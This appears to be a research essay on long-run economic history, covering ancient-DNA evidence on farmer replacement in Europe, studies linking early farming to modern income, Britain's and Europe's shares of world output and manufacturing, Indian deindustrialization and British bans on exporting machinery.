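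Farmers had been in central Europe for about 2,500 years by then. At Hanson's average rate, that is time for almost three doublings, or a nearly eightfold increase. But the herders were now part of the farming mode too. Zhur, Sharko and colleagues (2024), in *Human DNA from the oldest Eneolithic cemetery in Nalchik*, found a genetic link between an early community in the northern Caucasus and the first herders of the lower Volga, which suggests that farming reached the steppe from the Caucasus. So the people who took over much of Europe had adopted domesticated animals from others and then adapted herding to open grassland. The early start that had helped farmers against people who didn't farm did not protect them against people who had since learned to.

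Britain's farmers fared even worse. In *The Beaker Phenomenon and the Genomic Transformation of Northwest Europe* (2018), Iñigo Olalde and colleagues showed that at least 90% of the ancestry of people in Britain changed after the arrival of groups who used bell-shaped drinking cups known as Bell Beakers. Their data covered 400 people, 226 of them associated with Beaker objects. The newcomers had some farmer ancestry as well as steppe ancestry, but the 2018 analysis could not establish whether they had acquired the farmer ancestry in Britain or before they crossed the sea.

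The people of the Rhine-Meuse wetlands had an unusually high share of forager ancestry, which makes their descendants easy to recognize and helped researchers estimate how far newcomers replaced Britain's earlier farmers. In a 2026 paper, Olalde and colleagues reanalysed 28 Beaker users from Britain. Between 12% and 19% of their ancestry came from a population like the wetland farmers, and the rest came from Corded Ware groups. The model fitted the data without any contribution from Britain's own farmers. By the Early Bronze Age, once the mixture had stabilized, at most 8% of ancestry in Britain came from the earlier farmers, and possibly none. The estimate of replacement therefore rose from at least 90% to between 90% and 100%.

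Four other Beaker users, including the Amesbury Archer, a man with a rich grave near Stonehenge, did not fit the model. They may have had some local ancestors or come by another route. The archer probably grew up in or near the Alps. The last farmers in Britain before the Beaker period usually cremated their dead, which destroys DNA, so we cannot tell whether they disappeared quickly or lived alongside the newcomers for several generations.

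A regional genetic study, *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* (2026), reports a similar pattern. It examined 30 people from 12 burial sites in southwestern England and dated the change in ancestry to between 3100 and 2550 BC. The newcomers took over the earlier farmers' land and, at three of the sites, buried their dead in tombs those farmers had built.

The wetland people did not survive this period as a separate population either. When Corded Ware pottery reached them, they adopted it but hardly mixed with the people who made it. Of the three people with DNA from these settlements, two had between 12% and 16% of their ancestry from Corded Ware groups and the third had none. After 2500 BC the population changed sharply, and Beaker users in the same region got only 13% to 18% of their ancestry from the locals. People with some of this local ancestry then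 moved to Britain and replaced the farmers there. Some descendants of foragers who had been slow to take up farming thus replaced descendants of people who had farmed much earlier.

Changes in culture cannot be read directly from this genetic evidence. The Corded Ware pots in the wetlands show that objects can spread without many people moving. Beaker users in Iberia likewise had mostly local ancestry, unlike those in central Europe. In Britain, however, ancestry changed faster than customs for a while. People kept building and using monuments such as Stonehenge and Avebury, and the larger cultural changes came only in the 23rd century BC. *Spatiotemporal reconstruction of Corded Ware and Bell Beaker burial rituals* (2025) notes that archaeologists have objected to the uncritical use of genetic data to infer cultural change.

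Language may be the best sign that the newcomers from the steppe had influence as well as descendants. Some scholars used to think that the first farmers brought Europe the Indo-European languages, which include English, Greek and Russian. Ancient DNA has made this unlikely, according to *An Ancient DNA Pacific Journey* (2020), because the distribution of those languages matches the later migrations from the steppe much better. If so, the first farmers' languages mostly vanished too.

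### Inequality and rule among farmers

Archaeologists estimate how wealth was divided within farming societies by comparing house sizes, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every house is the same size and approaches 1 if one household has nearly all the space. *Greater Post-Neolithic Wealth Disparities in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica* (Kohler and colleagues, 2017) used house sizes from 63 sites and found typical coefficients of about 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for small-scale cultivators and 0.35 for full farming societies. It attributed the higher figures in Eurasia partly to large domestic animals, which let some households work much more land. A 2025 study by Kohler and others in *PNAS* covered more than 47,000 houses at over 1,100 sites. It found that lasting inequality usually appeared more than a thousand years after people began to grow crops and was greatest in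 the settlements at the top of a regional hierarchy. Villages outside such hierarchies often stayed fairly equal. Farming therefore seems to have made concentrated wealth possible without producing it straight away. House size is an imperfect measure of wealth, because a large house may hold a large family and because house size leaves out wealth held as herds, land and slaves.

It also can't show who obeyed whom, since a town with one palace might rule a hundred villages or none. For that we need evidence of states, such as written records. Regions that took up farming sooner tended to develop states sooner, according to research that Olsson and Paik cite. But the first states formed thousands of years after farming began, and by then many different peoples were farming.

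### Early farming and later income

Economists have tried to find out whether places that began farming early still benefit economically. The idea owes much to Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), which argued that Eurasia had the best wild plants and animals to domesticate. In Diamond's account, this let Eurasians develop states, science and weapons earlier, and by 1500 Europeans could use those advantages to conquer much of the world.

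Ola Olsson and Douglas Hibbs (2005) tested the argument in *Biogeography and Long-Run Economic Development* by comparing roughly a hundred countries. They found that countries in regions with more species suitable for domestication tend to be richer now, which they explained by an earlier move to farming. In *Agriculture, Diffusion and Development*, Louis Putterman (2008) dated the start of farming in each country by the earliest known farming within its present borders, and again found that an early start went with higher income. In a simple calculation using Putterman's dates for 158 countries, Olsson and Paik found that each extra thousand years of farming went with about 16% higher output per head in 2005.

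This effect is modest. At that rate, a 5,000-year lead would make one country about twice as rich as another, while the richest countries today produce dozens of times as much per person as the poorest.

Comparing territories can mislead because people move. Most inhabitants of the United States do not descend from the people who farmed there a thousand years ago. Putterman and Weil (2010), in *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long Run Determinants of Economic Growth*, dealt with this by estimating where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. For the United States, they could then use the farming history of Britain, West Africa and the other places its people came from. The adjustment hardly matters in Europe, since 97.5% of Europeans descend from people who were already there by 1500, according to Voth (2020) in *Persistence*.

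The dates when farming and the first states began predicted present income much better after this adjustment. This gave Putterman and Weil evidence that any advantage from a long farming history had moved with people rather than stayed with the land. A plausible mechanism, according to Voth, is the habits people acquire under states, such as paying taxes and accepting that only the state may use force.

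I would be wary of treating that as the only explanation.

Putterman and Weil also found that, within a country, ethnic groups from regions with long histories of farming and states tend to have higher incomes. In the Americas, many of those groups descend from colonists who took land from Indigenous people and enslaved Africans. Skills and habits may explain their higher incomes, but conquest may too, and a regression on ancestry cannot separate the two.

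*Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong, 2010) scores the technology of each modern country's territory in 1000 BC, AD 1 and 1500, and compares the scores with present income. For all three dates, places with more advanced technology tend to be richer today. Voth, who generally defends this kind of research, has doubts about the result. The scores for 1000 BC predict later technology rather poorly, so it is odd that they predict modern income. The scores for 1500 also favour Europe, with a point for each ocean a country's ships had crossed and many points for guns.

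Olsson and Paik found the opposite pattern within the area that got its farming from the Fertile Crescent (Europe, north Africa, the Middle East and southwest Asia). Across 64 countries there, each extra thousand years of farming went with about 39% lower output per head. If Italy had begun farming a thousand years earlier, this relationship implies its output per head in 2005 would have been about $11,800 instead of $19,400. The relationship held when they left out the Fertile Crescent, looked only at Europe, or controlled for Atlantic trade, religion and past empires.

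The two results are compatible. Countries that started farming earlier tend to be richer in a worldwide comparison, because the western zone started early and is richer on average than sub-Saharan Africa, which started late. Within the western zone, however, latecomers such as Denmark tend to be richer than pioneers such as Syria, and the same pattern holds within East Asia and within sub-Saharan Africa. An early start may therefore have helped a whole zone without helping the people who farmed first.

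The reversal took a long time. Olsson and Paik compared pre-industrial societies by population density, because better techniques then mostly led to more people. In AD 1, the places that had farmed longest still tended to be more densely populated. By 1000 the relationship was slightly negative but not statistically significant, and by 1500 it was clearly negative. Population estimates for AD 1 are rough, as the dispute over Kremer's figures shows, but on this evidence the earliest farmers' advantage lasted thousands of years and disappeared before industry began.

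Olsson and Paik suggest that early farming led to early states, whose rulers became very good at taxing their subjects and had little reason to share power. In their account, younger states in northern Europe had weaker rulers and eventually more representative governments, which were better for innovation. They illustrate this with a model of three imaginary countries that take up farming in 8500, 6000 and 3500 BC. The earliest is ahead in 2000 BC, the second has passed it by AD 100, and the last leads by AD 2000. Olsson and Paik call their findings suggestive. The model assumes that later adopters can reach a higher maximum productivity, so it shows how a reversal could happen but does not test whether their explanation is correct.

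### The trouble with neighbours

Denmark and Sweden took up farming at similar times and have similar incomes today. They also share a climate, a religious history and much else, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence. Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, argued in the first version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many studies linking the distant past to the present had overlooked this problem and greatly overstated the certainty of their results. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied simple checks for geographical trends to 25 such studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

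In a later version, Conley and Kelly (2024) demonstrate the problem with invented data. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each town a "historical" number and a "modern" one. Nearby towns had similar numbers, but the two sets were unrelated. A standard test should find a significant relationship about 5% of the time by chance, but it found one 38% of the time.

Conley and Kelly re-examined 30 published studies, including the one by Comin, Easterly and Gong. In the original regression of income on technology in 1000 BC, the p-value was 0.002, so a relationship at least that strong would be very unlikely if there were no real connection. When they added latitude and broad world regions, the p-value rose to 0.83, which is no evidence of a relationship. Their preferred method, which fits a flexible surface to the map and allows for similarity between neighbours, gave 0.23.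 Under that method, only 2 of the 30 studies remained significant at the 5% level.

Voth had objected that Kelly's 2019 version unfairly tested the first and simplest regression in each paper, since researchers usually add controls for geography later. In one study, of Protestantism and literacy in Prussia, random noise did better than the real variable 56% of the time in the simplest regression but only 1% of the time with the full set of controls. The objection was reasonable, and the 2024 version uses regressions with full controls. The Prussian result was still not significant, with a p-value of 0.12, though it may still be true. Conley and Kelly write of the distant past's influence in general that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

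The 30 did not include Putterman and Weil's regressions or Olsson and Paik's. Olsson and Paik did correct for similarity between neighbours, using Conley's 1999 method, but in the 2024 simulations this type of correction still gave too many false positives when neighbours were very alike. Their measure is also unusually prone to this problem. Farming spread so steadily from the Near East that Olsson and Paik could replace the dates with distance from Jericho and still get a significant result. Anything else that changes along a line from the Near East to northwestern Europe could therefore produce the same slope. They saw no good reason why a northern location in itself would make a country richer, but a reader who does will find their result much less persuasive.

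Comparisons within countries are more convincing, because regions of one country share a government and much of their history. Olsson and Paik found that within France, Italy, Spain and Turkey, regions that took up farming earlier are poorer. In Germany they are richer. The division between East and West, which lasted about forty years after the Second World War, may have hidden the effect of farming dates that differed by many centuries.

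## Output and territory since 1700: how far Britain and Europe pulled ahead

For the industrial transition we can compare the leader with everyone else directly, because historians have estimated how much most countries produced. Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, expressed the output of the whole world in a common currency, dollars at 1990 prices, for selected years over two millennia. Dividing each country's output by the world total in Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* gives these shares, in per cent:

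| Year | Britain | Western Europe, with Britain | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1 | 17.9 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| 1700 | 2.9 | 22.5 | 0.1 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| 1820 | 5.2 | 23.6 | 1.8 | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| 1870 | 9.1 | 33.6 | 8.9 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| 1913 | 8.3 | 33.5 | 19.1 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| 1950 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 1998 | 3.3 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 11.5 | 5.0 |

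Britain's share of world output peaked around 1870, at about 9%. China still produced nearly twice as much as Britain then, and India about a third more. Britain was the first country to industrialize but never had the world's largest economy, because by the time China's and India's shares had fallen below Britain's, the United States was well ahead.

Other historians have kept revising these estimates since Maddison's death in 2010. The latest release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden 2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. It gives world averages only from 1820, so people who want Britain's share in 1500 or 1700 still use Maddison's own table.

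### Whether Britain's share rose eightfold

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson states that Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and uses the figure to guess how far an AI leader's share might rise. A footnote gives the shares as 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900. But historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to around 1760, so most of those four centuries came before it.

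The size of the increase up to 1870 depends heavily on where we start counting:

| Starting date | Rise in Britain's share by 1870 | Rise in Western Europe's share by 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 8.0 times | 1.9 times |
| 1600 | 5.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 1700 | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1760 | 2.3 to 2.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 1820 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |

Maddison has no estimate for 1760, so that row is partly guesswork. If Britain's share of world output grew at a steady rate between 1700 and 1820, it was about 3.9% in 1760. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, reports that British output grew by 1.2% a year from 1760 to 1800 and 1.7% a year from 1800 to 1830. Working back from 1820 at those rates puts Britain's share in 1760 at about 3.2%. Either way, the share grew by a factor of between two and three during the industrial revolution.

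Some people would start later still. The University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project* (2024) notes that world growth began to accelerate only after 1820, despite earlier pockets of growth. Britain's share did not double from that date.

Part of the increase came from population growth rather than better techniques. Between 1700 and 1870 the British population grew from 8.6 million to 31.4 million, much faster than the world's. Britain's share of world population rose by a factor of about 1.7 and its income per head, relative to the world average, by a factor of about 1.8. Multiplied together, these give the threefold rise in its share of world output.

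Britain's growth advantage was also too small and brief for it to dominate world output. From 1820 to 1870, Britain's output grew about 2% a year, while the rest of the world's grew about 0.8%. If that gap had continued, Britain would have needed almost another 400 years to reach 90% of world output. Instead, the rest of the world grew slightly faster than Britain between 1870 and 1913.

### How anyone knows what was produced in 1700

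Governments began to calculate national output regularly only around the middle of the twentieth century, so every earlier figure is a reconstruction. Broadberry writes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (2021) that Maddison's pre-1870 figures contain a good deal of what Maddison's successors call "guesstimates". Maddison was open about this and hoped that publishing a number would provoke someone to find a better one. Broadberry complains that economists have since tested theories in leading journals using the figures while ignoring how fragile they are.

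Where records are plentiful, historians add up output one product at a time. For English farming, they multiply the acres under each crop by the yield per acre, using medieval estate accounts, lists of dead farmers' possessions, and later farm accounts. For iron, they count the blast furnaces and work out which were in use. Some other series measure output less directly. Broadberry and his colleagues use the number of book titles in the British Library's catalogue to estimate the output of books, and assume that domestic service grew in line with population.

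Where records are scarce, historians infer farm output from what people probably ate, given their wages and the price of food. They then use the share of people living in towns to stand for the share of output that came from outside farming. If farm output is $Q_A$ and the non-farm share is $n$, total output is

$$Q = \frac{Q_A}{1-n}$$

So a country that grew 80 units of food and had a fifth of its people in towns would have a total output of 100. The method is crude because villagers also wove cloth and townspeople were often more productive than farmers, though historians can adjust for the difference in productivity.

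Comparing incomes between countries also requires comparing prices. Maddison compared what money could buy in each country in 1990, then worked backwards using each country's growth rate, so a small error in annual growth becomes a large one after two centuries. Bolt and van Zanden tested this method against two newer ways of comparing prices and against independent studies of relative incomes before 1940. They concluded that the 1990 prices still gave the most plausible history. One of the newer methods produced incomes in many countries that were too low to survive on.

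Bolt and van Zanden also grade the data from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (estimates from a range of indirect evidence). For 1820, western Europe and East Asia get a 3, while South Asia and Africa get a 4. By 1870, western Europe has reached 2, but South Asia is still at 4. A country's share is its output divided by the world total, and that total is no more reliable than the weakest estimates for its large components.

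In Broadberry's scheme, a "rough estimate" may be wrong by 15% to 25% in either direction. An error of 20% in Britain's output in 1500 would alone put the rise by 1870 anywhere from 6.7 to 10 times. There is also reason to think the true rise was somewhat less than eightfold. Maddison's figures imply that British income per head grew by 75% between 1500 and 1700. Newer estimates that Crafts reproduces show English income growing by only 46%, because England was already richer in 1500 than Maddison thought. That change alone brings the rise since 1500 closer to sevenfold.

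Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* argues that if historians cannot produce reliable series even for Britain and the United States, the relative output of most countries in the past may be unknowable. That seems too pessimistic for the question here, because no plausible error would give Britain a third of world output in 1870 or make China's economy smaller than Britain's in 1820. But the data are not precise enough to support arguments that depend on the difference between a sixfold and an eightfold rise.

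### Manufacturing

Britain's lead was much larger in manufacturing than in total output. The usual source for manufacturing is a 1982 article by Paul Bairoch, *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980*, which estimated factory and handicraft production worldwide. The shares below, in per cent, are Bairoch's figures as reprinted by Crafts and, for 1800 and 1900, in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

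| Year | Britain | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 29.8 | 17.6 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 19.5 | 8.6 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 2.7 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The commonly cited figures for Britain, about 2% in 1750, 23% in 1880 and 14% in 1913, therefore match Bairoch's. Writers sometimes misdate the peak. *The Industrial Revolution* (Clarke 2014) puts Britain at 23% by the middle of the nineteenth century, about thirty years too early.

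This twelvefold rise is the best evidence for a dramatic British lead, and the lead would have been even larger in the newest industries. Bairoch thought that British factories accounted for about two thirds of the output of "new technology" industries around the middle of the century. A leading country could thus have most of the output of the newest industries, a fifth of all manufacturing and less than a tenth of the economy at the same time. A prediction that a new technology will concentrate economic power is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of these shares is meant.

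Bairoch's estimates for 1750 are necessarily rough. He put manufacturing output per head at 10 in Britain, 8 in China and 7 in India, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. Because output per head was so similar, China and India had most of the world's manufacturing on account of their large populations. If the Chinese figure were 7 instead of 8, China's share would fall by about three points and Britain's would hardly change. Errors of this kind therefore have little effect on the estimated rise in Britain's share, but they make the size of the fall in Asia's share less certain.

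On Bairoch's figures, Britain's manufacturing output grew by about three quarters between 1880 and 1913, while American output grew more than sixfold. By 1913 Germany had also narrowly overtaken Britain, with nearly 15% of the world total.

Individual industries could keep a lead for longer. Crafts reports that Lancashire had about 46% of the world's cotton spindles in 1850 and again in 1903, even though by then the technology was known everywhere and Lancashire wages were six times Japanese wages. He attributes this to having so many suppliers, skilled workers and merchants close together. Britain's share of world manufactured exports was also 43% in both 1850 and 1875. But he adds that concentrating on a few staple exports may have made it harder for newer industries to grow, and that the conditions behind Britain's early success were temporary.

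### From Europe to America and China

Hanson thinks Western Europe gained more on outsiders than Britain did on its neighbours. He draws on a model by Gregory Clark, Kevin O'Rourke and Alan Taylor, which he discussed in *Britain Was Too Small*. In the model, if high barriers had cut off Britain's trade, its income per head would have risen by 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45%. Losing access to the Americas alone would have made little difference, because other regions could have supplied the cotton, sugar and timber.

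The model is a good reason to doubt that Britain could have industrialized by itself, but it doesn't show that Britain failed to gain on its neighbours. On Maddison's figures, how much it gained again depends on the dates. Between 1700 and 1870 British output rose 2.5 times relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe's rose 1.7 times relative to the rest of the world. This is the opposite of what Hanson says, but he is right for 1820 to 1870, when the figures were 1.3 and 1.6. By then other Europeans had also begun to use the new methods, some much sooner than others, and by 1998 Britain had lost most of what it had gained on them since 1700.

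Western Europe's share of world output rose from 22% in 1700 to a peak of about a third by 1870, and stayed there until the First World War. Almost all of the increase came after 1820. Even at the peak, Europe was divided among rival states, none of which produced as much as a tenth of world output.

The United States passed Britain in total output soon after 1870 and had 27% of the world total in 1950, three times Britain's highest share. This was partly because Americans became more productive. American industry already produced 50% more per worker than British industry in 1870, and about twice as much by 1914, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*. But *British Economic Growth and Development* argues that the United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly because workers left farms and because services changed, since their position relative to Britain in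 manufacturing had changed much less.

Most of the difference in size between Western Europe's economy and those of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand came from population. OECD's *The World Economy* shows output growing 679-fold in the four settler countries between 1820 and 2001, and 47-fold in Western Europe. But population grew 35-fold in the settler countries and less than threefold in Western Europe, so output per head grew by broadly similar amounts, 19-fold and a little over 16-fold. The United States overtook Europe's economies largely by filling a continent with people who used much the same techniques as Europeans. Those people had taken most of the land from its previous inhabitants, so this was partly a case of displacement, like the spread of farming in Europe.

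Bairoch estimated that the United States made about 45% of the world's manufactures in 1953, when Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war. That is probably the largest share any country has had in the industrial era, and it lasted only a few years. China now leads, and Richard Baldwin calculated in *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower* (2024) that it makes 35% of the world's manufactures by gross value, more than the next nine countries together. Its share is about 29% by value added, which leaves out bought-in parts and materials.

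The ranking of countries by total output depends on how we convert currencies. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26% of world output and China about 17%. After allowing for lower prices in China, which is closer to what Maddison did, China produces almost 20% and the United States about 15%. Britain produces 2% or 3% on either measure, roughly its share in 1700. China produced about 22% in 1700, so its share today is also close to what it was before industrialization.

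### Output per head

British people grew richer even as Britain's share fell. Their average income rose from $3,190 in 1870 to $20,127 in 2001, according to Maddison's figures, reproduced in McCloskey's *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories* (2009). McCloskey objects to describing economic growth as a race, because countries that grow by borrowing techniques take nothing from the countries they borrow from. This is a fair point about living standards, but it is less helpful for questions about power, where relative size can matter a great deal.

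Incomes per head diverged much more than shares of world output would suggest, and the gaps have lasted much longer. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014) found in *GDP per capita since 1820* that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich by 1950. Maddison put the gap between the United States and Africa as a whole at 20 to 1 at the end of the twentieth century.

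In *Divergence, Big Time* (1997), Lant Pritchett, then at the World Bank, estimated the largest income gap that could have existed between rich and poor countries in 1870. Most poor countries have no good income figures for that year, but Pritchett estimated that no population could survive for long on less than about $250 a head at 1985 prices. He compared this minimum with American income in 1870, which is reasonably well known. He put the ratio between the richest and poorest countries at no more than about 9 in 1870, compared with 45 in 1990. The subsistence figure is open to argument, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of five for the gap not to have grown.

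Part of the income gap between Britain and China predates industrialization. In the figures Crafts reproduces, average income in Britain was 2.3 times China's in 1750 and 5 times by 1850. Britain industrialized first, although Holland was richer in 1750. Historians have argued for decades about when Europe drew ahead. Kenneth Pomeranz and others put it after 1800. Broadberry dates it to about 1700, after comparing the richest parts of Europe with similarly sized parts of Asia instead of comparing small European countries with all of China. On either date, most of the widening, known as the Great Divergence, came in the nineteenth century.

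In *Inequality Among World Citizens* (2002), François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson measured how this affected income inequality among all the world's people. They combined estimates of average income with estimates of how income was divided within 33 countries and groups of countries. They used the Theil index, a measure of inequality that splits exactly into differences between countries' averages and differences within countries. In 1820, differences between countries accounted for only about 12% of the total. The incomes of a landlord and a labourer in the same country differed far more than those of the average Briton and the average Indian. By 1992, differences between countries accounted for about 60%.

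That part has since shrunk. Lucas Chancel and Thomas Piketty, in *Global Income Inequality, 1820–2020* (2021), estimated it at 11% in 1820, 57% in 1980 and 32% in 2020. Their data are not identical to Bourguignon and Morrisson's, so small differences between the two sets of estimates mean little, but the fall since 1980 is clear. The growth of China and India accounts for much of the fall, because together they have over a third of the world's people.

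It is harder to say whether poor countries in general are catching up. Economists usually test this by asking whether countries that start poorer then grow faster, counting each country once, so that Chad matters as much as China. For most of the twentieth century, poorer countries did not grow faster. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian reported in *The new era of unconditional convergence* (2021) that they had done so since the mid-1990s, mainly because their own growth sped up. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found a similar change in *Converging to Convergence* (2021), but attributed it partly to slower growth in rich countries. By their estimate, incomes diverged at 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 and converged at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015.

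Convergence at 0.7% a year is very slow. A country with a tenth of another's income would grow only about 1.6 points faster, and the gap between them, measured in logarithms, would take about a century to halve. Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina disputed the finding in a published comment, arguing that the comparison ignores permanent differences between countries and that the trend towards convergence largely disappears when these are taken into account. Their objection concerns why countries converged more than whether the average gap narrowed.

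Convergence has not clearly continued, either. In its *Global Economic Prospects* of January 2025, the World Bank reported that income per head in developing countries other than China and India had grown about half a percentage point a year more slowly than in rich countries since 2014. The convergence that looked encouraging in 2021 was partly due to a commodity boom, and the pandemic and high debts have since hurt many poor countries.

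Bénétrix and two co-authors found that manufacturing output per head tended to grow faster in countries with less industry from 1920 to 1990. Factories were therefore spreading for decades while average incomes were still moving apart. A country can build a steel mill or a textile industry while most of its people remain on small farms.

### Whether output became control

Europeans used much of their lead to bring other people under their rule. Philip Hoffman, an economic historian, reports in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. The 1914 figure includes Europe and former colonies such as the United States and Brazil, which had long governed themselves. The British Empire was the largest, with about a quarter of the world's land and a similar share of its people at its peak around 1920.

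Much of this conquest came before industry could have caused it. In 1800 Britain still had less than 5% of the world's manufacturing, and Spain and Portugal, which had taken most of Latin America, had hardly begun to industrialize. Hoffman attributes this early conquest to centuries of war among European states, which had made them unusually good with gunpowder weapons. Old World diseases also killed a large part of the population of the Americas. Industry then made conquest cheaper and let Europeans take places they had previously found too difficult to conquer, including most of Africa's interior.

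Britain's economic weight was much greater if we count the territories it ruled as well as its own output. In 1870 Britain, India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced about 23% of world output, more than half of it in India. This is nearly eight times Britain's own share in 1700, so a version of the eightfold figure does hold for the industrial period. But the increase reflects conquest more than growth, and ruling an economy is very different from owning its output. Most Indians lived close to subsistence and consumed nearly all of what they produced. The British government could tax them, recruit them as soldiers and set their tariffs, but it could not spend India's national income as its own.

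### Indian manufacturing under British rule

India is the main case for the view that colonial rule held followers back. Its share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5% in 1750 to 1.4% in 1913. Much of this fall came from growth elsewhere, but India's manufacturing per head also fell, from 7 to 2 on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100 (Bairoch's figures, also given by Macmillan). Because India's population grew over the period, total output fell proportionally less than output per head, though still by more than half.

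In the early eighteenth century, Indian cotton cloth was so much cheaper than British cloth that Parliament banned most of it. After 1813, when the East India Company lost its monopoly of trade with India, Indian imports of machine-made British cloth grew rapidly. Indian cloth still paid heavy duties in Britain for years, while British cloth paid very little in India. By the 1880s, imports supplied about three fifths of the cloth that Indians bought. When the colonial government put a small duty on imported cloth in the 1890s, it taxed Indian mills at the same rate so that they would gain no advantage. An independent government would almost certainly have acted differently.

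Some of the best-known evidence on jobs comes from Amiya Bagchi's 1976 study of Bihar, in eastern India. He compared a survey from 1809–13 with the 1901 census and found that the share of people who depended on industry had fallen from 18.6% to 8.5%. Marika Vicziany replied that the early survey was too unreliable to support the comparison. The surveyor's counts of spinners, in particular, involved a lot of guessing, and many of the women he counted spun only part of the time.

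David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson divided India's industrial decline into two periods in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (2008). Before about 1810, they argue, the main cause was the collapse of the Mughal empire, along with more frequent droughts. Poor harvests raised grain prices, and weavers' wages had to rise with them, which made Indian cloth less competitive. After that, cheap British factory goods became the main cause. On their account, British technology caused much of the damage, and British policy caused less of it.

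Tirthankar Roy, a historian at the London School of Economics, doubts that decline is the right description. Hand spinners lost their work, but hand weavers could buy cheap machine-made yarn, and many survived by weaving kinds of cloth that factories made badly. Indian businessmen also built a substantial mill industry in Bombay and Ahmedabad. Both arguments can be partly right, because spinning employed far more people than weaving, and an industry can lose most of its workers while the rest become more productive.

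China is a useful comparison because Europeans never ruled most of it. Its manufacturing per head fell from 8 to 3 on Bairoch's scale, almost as much as India's. This suggests that competition from factories would have destroyed much of India's handicraft production under any government. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had forced China to keep its tariffs low after the Opium War of 1839–42, and the Chinese figures are doubtful. Neither case shows how soon an independent India would have built its own factories, which is probably where colonial rule mattered most.

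### The end of the empires

No industrial power ever ruled the others. Britain could dictate terms to China in 1842, but it never governed France, Germany or the United States, and by 1913 Germany and the United States had overtaken it in manufacturing. Several states had gained from industry, and they used much of their new wealth to arm against each other. Two world wars then left the European empires too weak and indebted to hold on to colonies whose people increasingly demanded independence. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947. Most of Africa followed in the 1950s and 1960s, and Portugal gave up its main African colonies in 1975, less than a century after Europeans had taken control of most of the continent's interior.

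Settlers stayed in charge after independence where they had become the majority, but large existing populations under European rule, as in India or Nigeria, eventually took back their governments. On Maddison's figures, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand produced 25% of the world's output in 1998, and Britain produced 3%.

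## Studies of technology transfer: how industry reached other countries

British governments did not want industry to spread. They banned the export of certain machines from 1695 until 1843, and for about a century they also barred skilled workers from taking their trades abroad. By the time Parliament lifted the export ban, Belgium, France and the United States were making and exporting their own machinery.

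### The British bans

Parliament banned the export of knitting frames in 1695. From 1718, anyone who enticed a skilled worker abroad risked a fine and prison, and a worker who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. Parliament banned more exports as British industry grew. Acts of 1774, 1781 and 1782 covered textile machinery, and those of 1785 and 1786 added tools for working metal and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. An act of 1799 made it an offence to recruit coal miners for work abroad.

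The penalties were severe on paper. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, warned that they applied to models, plans and machine parts as well as whole machines. A captain who knowingly let prohibited tools on board owed £100, several years' wages for a labourer. The officer who seized the tools received half of what they sold for, according to another notice.

Foreign governments and businessmen recruited British workers anyway. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes the career of John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who spent decades helping the French government collect English tools and samples and hire experienced English workmen. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship with a partner of Richard Arkwright, the pioneer of water-powered cotton spinning, sailed for the United States in 1789 without a government's help. He carried no drawings,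 which customs officers could have found. A merchant in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, already owned some spinning machines that didn't work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power.

William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, probably undermined British policy more than Slater did, because Slater had given a working mill to one American firm while Cockerill and his family sold machines to any buyer. Cockerill started building wool-spinning machines in 1799 at Verviers, in what is now Belgium. In 1817 his son John opened a works at Seraing, near Liège, which went on to produce iron, steam engines and locomotives.

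Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, traced the bans through the records of the Board of Trade, which did much to coordinate them. He found that officials could be very ingenious, but that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. In 1824, for example, Parliament let skilled workers emigrate but kept the ban on exporting machines, so a mechanic could move to Belgium and build a machine that his old employer could not legally ship there. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a commentary on Jeremy's article that compares the bans with current American export controls on chips, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

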